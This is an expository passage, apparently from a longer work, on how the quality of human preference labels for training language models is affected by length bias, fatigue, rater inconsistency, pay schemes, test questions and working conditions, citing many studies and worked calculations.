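Even when raters are experts, it can be hard to tell whether they are judging quality or length. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to compare legal documents written by a language model, which they had instructed to write at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level 67% of the time. But that document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the result could reflect legal judgment, a preference for length or both.

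To find out, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent documents and had the model write new versions of the weaker ones to reverse the difference in length. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs, all of which they had seen in their original form.

The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues divided the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

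before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0. By this calculation, about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length, and an excellent document would beat a weaker one of equal length 57% of the time. The estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and the share not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57% of the original advantage.

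The calculation also assumes that rewriting the responses changed only their length. Yang and colleagues point out that this may be false, because a longer response has room for more useful analysis. Some of the new versions may therefore have been the better responses.

The lawyers' speed is another reason to suspect a shortcut. Each lawyer made three comparisons among the three documents in a task, and the median comparison took 1.9 minutes. Judging by the reported differences in length, the documents in a typical task had something like 4,800 words in total, so reading them all in that time would mean reading about 800 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed. Some lawyers must have skimmed, although an experienced lawyer may know which passages to look for.

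Clinicians' preferences can also differ from their own assessments of accuracy and safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 choices from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the responses for accuracy and harmlessness. The most preferred model received a failing harmlessness score in 18% of ratings, while the model ranked second to last in preference received one in only 7%. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so these figures are not a fair ranking of their safety.

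Elhassan and colleagues also report that "surface" features explained slightly more of the variation in choices than the accuracy and harmlessness scores did. These features included the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and a doctor has good reason to choose the more complete of two equally safe answers. The safety scores came from the same people as the choices, so the result doesn't show that doctors failed to notice errors. It shows that the question "which response is better?" covers more than safety, and that people may answer it accordingly.

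### Telling a shortcut from a reasonable preference

Length and structure are sometimes part of quality. A complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one, and a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow. The French votes provide some support for this. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking of models closer to their measured abilities, which it should have done if formatting only misled voters. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of capability was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after, a difference that could be chance.

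They conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can separate bias from quality. Such an experiment is necessary but may not be enough, because raters who prefer a neatly formatted version of the same text may be taking a shortcut or may find that version more useful.

If quality is what careful raters would prefer, a second way to test whether formatting is a shortcut or a real benefit is to vary how closely raters read. In Xing's formula, η + β × Δ, a shortcut belongs in the default η, which doesn't depend on attention, while a real benefit belongs in the quality difference Δ, whose weight β increases as raters pay more attention.

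The table gives the predicted share of raters who choose the formatted response. Hurried raters have a β of 0.2 and careful raters a β of 1. Formatting adds 1 to η if it is a shortcut and 1 to Δ if it is a benefit. In the last two rows, the formatted response also contains an error that lowers its quality by 2.

| Pair | Role of formatting | Hurried raters | Careful raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | Shortcut | 73% | 73% |
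| Same content | Real benefit | 55% | 73% |
| Formatted response has an error | Shortcut | 65% | 27% |
| Formatted response has an error | Real benefit | 45% | 27% |

The two explanations predict the same choices from careful raters, so telling them apart requires giving the same pairs to hurried raters too. A real benefit should influence choices more when people read closely, while a shortcut should have the same influence on both groups, or less on careful raters if close reading makes people drop the habit. Hurried raters who rely on the shortcut will mostly choose the wrong response in the pairs with an error, so those pairs show how much harm it does.

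In a good experiment, researchers would therefore write correct and incorrect versions of each response, show both with and without the cue, and randomly assign raters to judge them quickly or to check them with ample time. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read closely may differ from those who don't. None of the studies described here did all three. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the cue but not the reading time, and Yang and colleagues changed length without keeping the content fixed.

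The French data offer the closest thing to a comparison between levels of attention, because some people voted after one question while others continued the conversation first. In the full analysis, bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% among those who voted after one question but only 3% among those who continued. The effect of varied vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, was similar in both groups (16% and 14%). These results would fit if people used bold text partly as a shortcut and relied on it less as they engaged more. But users chose whether to continue, and a longer conversation does not prove closer reading.

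## Long queues: fatigue, drift and raters who contradict themselves

People in the reading studies judged only a few pairs each, whereas a paid rater may work through hundreds. A long queue can affect a rater's choices through fatigue, drift or satisficing. Fatigue builds up within a session and should ease after a break. Drift is a change in the standard a rater applies, and it can develop over weeks without the rater feeling tired. Satisficing means settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one, and a rater can do it from the first pair of the day. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick borrowed the word from Herbert Simon to describe people who save effort when they answer questionnaires.

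In Xing's formula, η + β × Δ, fatigue would lower the attention β as a session goes on, and satisficing would keep it low throughout. Drift would change the default η, or the rater's idea of what makes a response better. A break should therefore help with fatigue but not with satisficing or drift.

### The order of items within a session

*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a laboratory study, reports that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling.

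Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people's judgments change with the order in which they see items. An abstract from Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes the direction of the effect in one task, where researchers grouped tweets at random into ordered batches of 50 and each annotator labelled one batch. In all five versions of the task, the later a tweet came in its batch, the less likely the annotator was to mark it as hateful or offensive. If chance determined the order, later tweets were no milder on average, so the change was in the annotators. They may have been saving effort by leaving boxes unticked, or they may have become used to insults. Either way, the errors went in one direction, so they biased the labels rather than just adding noise.

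The items a rater has just judged can also change their standard. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed more objective than it otherwise would have.

Comparing two responses protects preference labels from some of these effects. If a rater becomes stricter and takes ten points off every score, the same response still wins. Studies in which people label single items may therefore overstate how much a change of mood affects preference labels. But comparison doesn't help if tiredness changes what a rater looks at. A tired rater who relies more on length will lean towards the longer response in every pair.

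### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelling 3,565 Setswana tweets by sentiment. After some training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between mid-March and late May, and the software recorded the time of every label.

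Agreement between students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two students gave the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and about 70% of the time in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Runs of identical labels also grew longer, averaging 1.4–1.5 labels during training and 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but it could also reflect drift toward one label. If tweets arrive in random order, a student who reads every word and labels 60% of them neutral, 25% negative and 15% positive will produce runs averaging 1.8.

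Working speed had no clear link with agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. However, students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and their pace had already levelled off when agreement dropped most sharply. They also spent about as long on tweets when they agreed as when they disagreed.

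Agreement was also higher when the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. It was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. The students may also have been sitting together and talking. The software didn't show them each other's labels, but to reach the same tweet within a minute 901 times, they must have moved through the queue almost in step. If they were talking, early agreement was artificially high, and part of the decline came from their no longer working together. Tests and deadlines may also have contributed, since they coincided with the fifth batch.

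With three annotators and no verified labels, the study can't show that accuracy fell, let alone that preference labels get worse over a long project. It is more useful for showing that monitoring can miss a decline. Agreement across the whole dataset was 0.76, which researchers conventionally call excellent, so the decline wasn't visible in that figure. Tracking the annotators' speed would not have revealed it either.

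Inattentive raters are easier to detect if the software places the two responses at random. Quality is then unrelated to position, so a rater who picks the left response twenty times in a row has probably stopped reading. This test would miss a rater who always picked the longer response. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, discarded work from annotators who chose the same side almost every time. It also shuffled the 200 comparisons and allowed breaks, which limits the effects of fatigue but doesn't measure them.

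### Crowd workers who stayed accurate

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found no clear signs of fatigue among workers on Mechanical Turk, though they had expected to. They analysed nine million annotations from three tasks, focusing on workers who had completed at least 100 rounds of a task, or about five to seven hours of work.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
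|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers also became about 25% faster at checking, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per item, without becoming less accurate, so speed was again a poor indicator of quality.

A few workers did start to satisfice, writing generic phrases that would suit almost any image. By the researchers' measure, they made up about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions. The phrases were true, so they counted as accurate.

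In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues then tested whether people do only as much as they must. Some workers needed a score of 70% to have their work accepted, and others needed 96%. The threshold had no significant effect on accuracy, and even workers who could see that they needed only 70% averaged about 94%. The threshold did affect who stayed, as 200 of the 267 workers who needed 96% and could see their scores stopped once they fell below it.

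Crowd workers' freedom to leave may explain much of the difference from the Setswana study. A worker who is tired or doing badly can stop, so the data don't include the labels they would have given later. The students were committed to finishing their batches, even during tests.

The results may not carry over to comparing long responses, because deciding whether a picture shows an elephant's trunk takes seconds. Hata and colleagues also measured progress as a percentage of all the work each person did on a task, which could span many sessions, so if everyone became careless in the last half hour of each session, the lapses would be spread along the whole curve. Because the researchers mostly judged accuracy by other workers' majority votes, they could also have missed a decline that everyone shared. However, their own checks of a sample matched the majority 98.2% of the time. The study is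 good evidence that months of simple, repetitive work need not reduce accuracy, but much weaker evidence about accuracy at the end of a long day of comparing essays.

### Asking the same rater twice

Researchers can measure a rater's consistency by repeating items without telling the rater. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which examines a common phrasing in research papers, repeated 80 items this way. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them, and the other did so on 67.

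The second annotator's labels also show how to tell drift from fatigue. The annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue should have changed it during a batch, so the jump looks like drift. The jump may also have had a specific cause, since the researchers analysed the first batch before labelling of the second began.

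For pairs of model responses, the best available figure is the 68% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. A simple calculation shows how firm a preference this implies. If a rater chooses one response with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A match rate of 68% corresponds to a p of 0.8, which means the rater would choose the favoured response four times in five. The table groups the comparisons by how strong the rater's preference was the first time.

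| First answer | Same response three days later | Equivalent lean |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85–15 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71–29 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80–20 |

People seem to change their minds more often about close calls, although with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. The leans are also only rough estimates. Participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which would lower the match rate even if they never switched sides. Some may also have remembered their first answers, which would raise it.

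Two different raters who both leaned 80–20 toward the same response would also agree only 68% of the time. That is between the 63% Bai and colleagues reported for Anthropic's data and the 73% Ouyang and colleagues reported for OpenAI's. Raters could therefore disagree this often even if they all had the same tastes. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* found inconsistency in hate speech labelling too, where people agreed with themselves significantly less than researchers implicitly assume.

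### Inconsistent raters and harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters can change what a dataset appears to show. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving these raters out flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests to a chatbot, with no responses to compare.

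Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for randomly chosen prompts

where the random prompts come from the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average.

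The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The published 18.6% roughly matches the two counts added together, so the effect of leaving out inconsistent raters appears to be smaller than that figure.

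A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a rater contradicted themselves, either. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with different levels of harm. All else being equal, a rater who scores a mild request about theft 20 and a serious one 90 will have a higher ratio than a rater who scores both 90, but may have read more carefully. The selection also aimed for 84% of prompts in the middle of the harm range, where a small change in scores can flip a verdict. The result shows that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, but not that the inconsistent raters were inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

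### Inattention, a close call or no settled view

PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their conversations with chatbots, contains clearer contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

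The researchers classified 25 of the cases as ratings with no real opinion behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, and 4 as problems with the rating process. The remaining case seemed to be a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions depend heavily on interpretation. They assumed, for example, that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting. The scale may also have caused the inconsistency, because it isn't obvious what number an adequate greeting deserves. A rater who has no fixed number for it might still consistently prefer it to a rude one.

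Different causes of inconsistency should leave different patterns in the labels:

| Cause | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A chatbot repeated the user's question word for word, and one person rated this 47 on one occasion and 1 on another | Reversals even when one response is clearly better, and fewer when raters have more time |
| A close call | Participants reversed "slightly better" choices more often than "much better" ones | Reversals mostly on pairs that also divide careful raters |
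| No settled view | One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Answers that change with wording or context, even when raters read closely |

Wording did matter in PluriHarms. When two prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, 17% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one version and 0 in another. Only 5% of raters differed this much on a pair of harmless questions about executives' education. Survey research cited in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) likewise finds that wording and order affect opinion questions more than factual ones.

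Ghafouri and colleagues use this pattern to answer the objection that the raters were simply not paying attention. They add that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Both points count against inattention as the only cause. But someone can pass an occasional check and still skim the next item, and skimming makes them more likely to react to a single alarming word, so inattention and sensitivity to wording can occur together.

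Showing a rater the same pair twice under the same conditions can't distinguish a close call from a difference the rater overlooked. More time on the second attempt would help, because it should make only the overlooked difference clearer.

Consistency is also no guarantee of accuracy. Filtering out inconsistent raters would keep everyone who always picks the longer response.

### What response times reveal

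If response times could identify hurried labels, developers would not need to pay for repeats. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use response times for a related purpose, measuring how strong each preference was. Their method assumes that people decide faster when they strongly prefer one response. It ranks choices from fastest to slowest separately for each rater, because some people are slow at everything. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score differences.

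In simulations where response speed reflected strength of preference, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% as much data. On MultiPref, with real choices by 227 crowdworkers, response times were not a useful signal, even when the researchers grouped comparisons by length. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked much better, raising the reward model's score on a standard test by 3.0 percentage points. The raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

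Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's extra questions obscured the link between response time and preference strength, since raters also had to judge separate criteria and justify their choices. Simpler tasks might give better results. But some raters answer quickly because they have barely read the responses, and training that treats every fast answer as a strong preference would give their answers extra weight.

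### When many raters shift together

One tired or distressed rater does limited damage if the others are fresh. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about conditions that affect many raters at once. Large annotation projects often rely on a few contractors, whose workers may share schedules, workloads and exposure to disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

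In their model, if a fraction f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, that response's share of votes rises by f × δ. With a fifth of labels affected and a δ of 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted score difference goes from 0 to 0.12. The shift is small for any one pair, but it recurs wherever the same kind of response appears.

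Hiring more people from the same workplace doesn't remove the shift. Shared conditions also make each additional rater less informative. For raters in groups of n whose answers have a correlation of ρ (rho) within the group, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much independent information as 48 people. The correlation is illustrative, because nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

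The hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. Their most direct prediction is that raters' liking for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires work histories that companies don't publish. Outsiders can look for an unusually comforting style in finished models, but a company may have intended that style.

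The same reasoning would apply to ordinary tiredness if it made many raters rely more on length. In the tweet batches, later items received fewer hate speech labels, so position in a queue can shift people's answers in one direction. Such a shift might not reduce agreement at all. Abdulmumin and colleagues could detect a change in their three students only because the students' answers had stopped shifting together, or had never done so.

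### The missing test on pairs of responses

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of a queue of model responses and checked the labels against verified quality. The closest is *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), in which fifteen professional annotators judged pairs by simple choice, on a five-point scale or with sliders for support and opposition. Du reports that annotation quality fell by 0.08 per hour with simple choices and by 0.03 with the sliders.

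These figures are hard to use because Du doesn't define the quality measure, and each method had only five annotators. If 0.08 meant eight percentage points of accuracy, someone who started at 90% would be down to chance after five hours. None of the longer studies found a decline that steep. Du was also introducing the slider method, which performed best on nearly every measure.

A convincing test would place pairs with known answers at random points in queues of different lengths and compare accuracy early and late. In some pairs, the better response should be the shorter one, to show whether tired raters guess or simply choose the longer response. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% would take roughly 1,100 judgments of known pairs at each end of the queue, and more if each rater contributed many of them. Repeating a few pairs without telling raters, some before a break and some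 after, would help separate fatigue from drift.

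## Pay, instructions and quality checks

Developers already mix pairs with known answers into rating queues, mostly to decide which raters to pay or keep. They need these checks because a rater who picks the worse response loses nothing directly, unlike a shopper who has to live with a poor kettle. The mistake instead harms the company and later the model's users. Careful rating also takes effort, and ten minutes spent checking a citation can't be spent on the next task.

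The company can hardly tell careful labels from careless ones, because it doesn't know the right answers for the pairs it is having labeled. As an invented example, suppose that ten minutes of checking would cost a rater $2.50 in lost earnings, that one task in twenty is a hidden test, and that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one a fifth of the time. A rater who cared only about money would check only if failing a test cost more than $250 (2.50 / (0.05 × 0.2)). Most people don't care only about money, and the crowd workers studied by Hata and colleagues did far better work than they had to. But the example shows that an occasional test gives raters little financial reason to work slowly and carefully.

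### What the company sees and what the rater chooses

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The company (the principal) offers a contract, the rater (the agent) decides how hard to work, and the company sees only signs of that effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* applies the theory to preference labels. In its model, a rater judges a share a (η in the paper) of the pairs attentively and flips a coin for the rest. Attention becomes more tiring as a approaches 1. Raters also dislike risk, so they would rather have a certain $10 than an even chance of $20 or nothing. The company sets the pay scheme first, knowing that the rater will respond to it, and must offer enough for the rater to take the job.

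The company never observes a and can check only n of the labels. The paper compares two ways of checking them. The first is to have an expert judge the same pairs, which works badly when the pairs are close. If careful raters and the expert would each choose response A 60% of the time, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert on 52% of such pairs, and a rater who guesses at random agrees on 50%. For three of the four datasets the paper examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels to tell careful raters from careless ones. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the company might as well have the expert do the rating.

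The other way is to show raters some pairs twice. The probability that the two answers match is

1/2 + a × (1 − δ)/2

where δ (delta) measures how unstable an attentive rater's own choices are. If δ is 0, an attentive rater always matches and a coin-flipper matches half the time, so repeats are far more informative than an expert on close pairs. The paper expects δ to be small and uses 0.02 in its main simulations of pay. People may be less stable than that. The participants who repeated comparisons after three days matched 68% of the time, which would imply a δ of 0.64 if they had all been fully attentive.

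The model also represents inattention only as random choice, which leaves out raters who follow a simple rule. A rater who always picks the longer response would match every time and earn the full bonus.

### Why extra checks help slowly

Many companies would find it natural to pay a base rate plus a bonus for passing a test. Suppose the company repeats 100 pairs, δ is 0, and the bonus requires at least 90 matches. A rater who attends to 90% of pairs matches on 95% of them and earns the bonus about 99% of the time. If the company instead repeats 400 pairs and keeps the pass mark at 90%, the same rater would almost never fail, so they can reduce their attention to 86% of pairs and still pass about 99% of the time.

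The company can raise the pass mark to restore the rater's effort. Raters who do the agreed amount of work will then sometimes fail through bad luck, and because they dislike risk, the company has to pay them more to accept the contract. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this arrangement with an ideal one in which the company could see attention directly. The company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to

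1 / √(n × ln n)

If raters did not adjust their effort, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to a broad class of effort measures.

The slow rate applies to all-or-nothing bonuses. If the company pays a little for each check a rater passes, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no contract can improve on that rate. The table shows what the formulas imply for a company that starts with 100 checks, but the numbers are only a guide because the formulas describe behaviour for large n.

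| Pay scheme | Checks needed to halve the loss | Checks needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One bonus for passing the test | about 320 | about 5,400 |
| A payment for each check passed | 200 | 1,000 |

If raters were indifferent to risk, payment per check would remove the loss entirely, however few checks there were.

### Test questions that look like ordinary ones

Both kinds of contract need checks that raters can't recognise. A standard attention check in a survey contains an instruction, such as "please select the first option". A golden question looks like any other item but has a nearly certain answer. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of check by asking 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were tests. Half the participants received golden questions, and the other half received the same two pairs with an added sentence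 telling them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both tests right.

| Type of test | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated good raters from weaker ones more clearly than the other test did, but the advantage could be chance. Each person judged only seven ordinary pairs, so the two differences amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question. The ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, which made them easier to judge than many pairs in real rating work. Everyone had the same bonus at stake, so the experiment can compare how well the tests identify careful raters but can't show whether either test makes people more careful.

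There is still good reason to expect golden questions to work better than attention checks. In one of the attention checks, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and an added sentence tells raters to select the response that explains how. Raters passed by following this instruction and ignoring the content. The check tests whether they read the prompt to the end, but not whether they compared the responses.

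Liu and colleagues chose golden questions by using a reward model to find pairs with nearly certain answers. For most of the datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded labels on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of text labelling, took its four test questions from items on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Both methods can build raters' shared errors into the test. If most raters favour longer responses, and a reward model has learned to do so from their labels, the pairs that look most certain will tend to be those in which the longer response won. A rater who always picks the longer response will then pass. To catch that rater, the company needs some pairs in which the shorter response is better, and it has to establish this by checking the facts instead of counting raters' votes.

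Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions, because raters can learn to exploit a small set.

### When higher pay improves accuracy

In early experiments, Mason and Watts (2009) found that Mechanical Turk workers completed more tasks when they were paid more, but were no more accurate. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. But paying workers for completing a set amount of work (a quota) produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment for each item (a piece rate).

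Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) showed in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that the effect of pay depends on the task. They offered workers a base payment of $0.50 and offered some, chosen at random, an extra $1 for good work.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
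| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No significant effect overall |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No significant effect |

Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses improve quality only on tasks where extra effort improves it. Workers transcribing handwriting had little room to improve, because they already got 95% of the words right. Those transcribing speech got only 75% right, but extra effort apparently didn't help. The researchers recommend first running a small pilot at a fixed rate to see whether people who take longer do better. The pilot would give only indirect evidence, because careful workers may both take longer and be more capable.

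The size and terms of the bonus mattered too. A $0.05 bonus had little or no effect on proofreading. A bonus that required workers to find every typo their colleagues had found was not significantly better than no bonus, perhaps because some people gave up. An unconditional extra dollar helped about as much as one that workers had to earn, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

That last result seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers fear the employer will reject poor work and pay nothing, so better-paid workers have more to lose. When they told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee payment, those workers found 1.5 fewer typos on average. So even a flat payment gives people a reason to be careful if they think someone might check their work.

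Comparing two responses probably combines both kinds of task. Checking citations is like proofreading, where more time uncovers more errors. Choosing between two jokes may be more like transcribing unclear speech. If so, higher pay should help raters most in catching factual errors, which hurried raters are also most likely to miss. None of these experiments used pairs of model responses, so this remains a prediction.

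A bonus did not improve accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. Half of them could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The prize may have seemed out of reach, or the task may have been too difficult for effort to help. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although a regression that controlled for other factors found that slower workers were more accurate.

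*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites another reason the average effects of pay can be small. In work by Yin and Chen, very engaged and very disengaged workers hardly responded to money, while those in between did better when they could earn more. Low pay can also change who takes the job, because people leave when an offer is below the minimum they would accept.

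### Paying raters to agree

Most pairs have no verified answer, so a company may want to reward raters for agreeing with each other, which can work. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen that compared many incentive schemes. Penalising workers for disagreeing with others was one of the two most effective schemes. It raised the average number of correct answers by nearly half an answer, from 2.08.

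A bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague gives raters a reason to predict the majority. Suppose a careful rater notices that the longer of two responses contains an invented quotation, but expects 60% of the other raters to miss it and choose that response. That rater would expect to win the bonus 60% of the time by picking the worse response and 40% of the time by picking the better one. All raters then have a reason to use length to predict what the others will choose.

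Paying raters for agreement brings back the crowd influence that separate rating was supposed to remove. Like Adler's listeners, these raters gain from liking what others like. They can coordinate without seeing each other's votes by following the same surface cue. Penalties for disagreement are therefore safest where most raters would find the right answer anyway.

### Timers, unpaid hours and cancelled projects

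In practice, raters often have limited time to work carefully. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian report on people who rated responses from Google's Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contains two such responses, reading them at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so the shorter limit reduces the time for checking and deciding from 26 minutes to 11. Time limits mainly reduce checking, because raters have to read at least part of the responses to give any answer.

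*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Across the whole sample, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. The median wage was $15 an hour. The survey covers many kinds of data work, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's questions. It also did not measure the accuracy of the workers' labels, only their opinions about it.

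Unpaid time can add to the pressure to hurry. Two thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a job that pays $15 an hour yields less than $10 for each hour worked. Anyone paid by the task can recover some of that lost pay by working faster. Raters can also save time by handing the work to a chatbot, as some of OpenAI's trainers did, according to the headline of Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026).

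Specialists can be offered far more. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, lists advertised rates for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 that ranged from $24 an hour at one company to $300 at another. Actual earnings may differ. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports much lower pay for workers who labelled toxic text to make ChatGPT safer, which is a different task from comparing responses.

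Good hourly pay doesn't guarantee steady work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, follows a former journalist it calls Katya, who worked for the data company Mercor. Before she could start, she had to install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project paused after two days and later ended. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. The work was to assess conversations for qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Having just lost one project without warning, she kept working until she had to sleep.

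Her story is only one case, but it shows how insecure work can lead to long sessions even without a quota. Hata's crowd workers could stop when they were tired, but someone who expects the project to disappear has a reason to keep going. Monitoring software may confirm that she was at her desk at midnight, but it can't measure how carefully she was comparing tone.

### Instructions decide which qualities count

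Unlike shoppers, who decide for themselves what makes a product good, raters usually receive guidelines, and changing the guidelines can change the correct label. Ouyang and colleagues told OpenAI's labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If one response is more helpful and the other is more truthful, the same careful rater could choose the first under the training instructions and the second under the evaluation instructions.

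Guidelines can raise agreement by clearing up a misunderstanding, for example by explaining that "helpful" doesn't mean emotionally supportive, or by telling raters how to resolve a real disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters care most about accuracy and 40% about warmth, and they must choose between a more accurate response and a warmer one. Two randomly chosen raters will agree 52% of the time. If the guidelines put accuracy first and everyone follows them, agreement rises to 100%, but the labels no longer reflect the 40% who would have chosen the warmer response.

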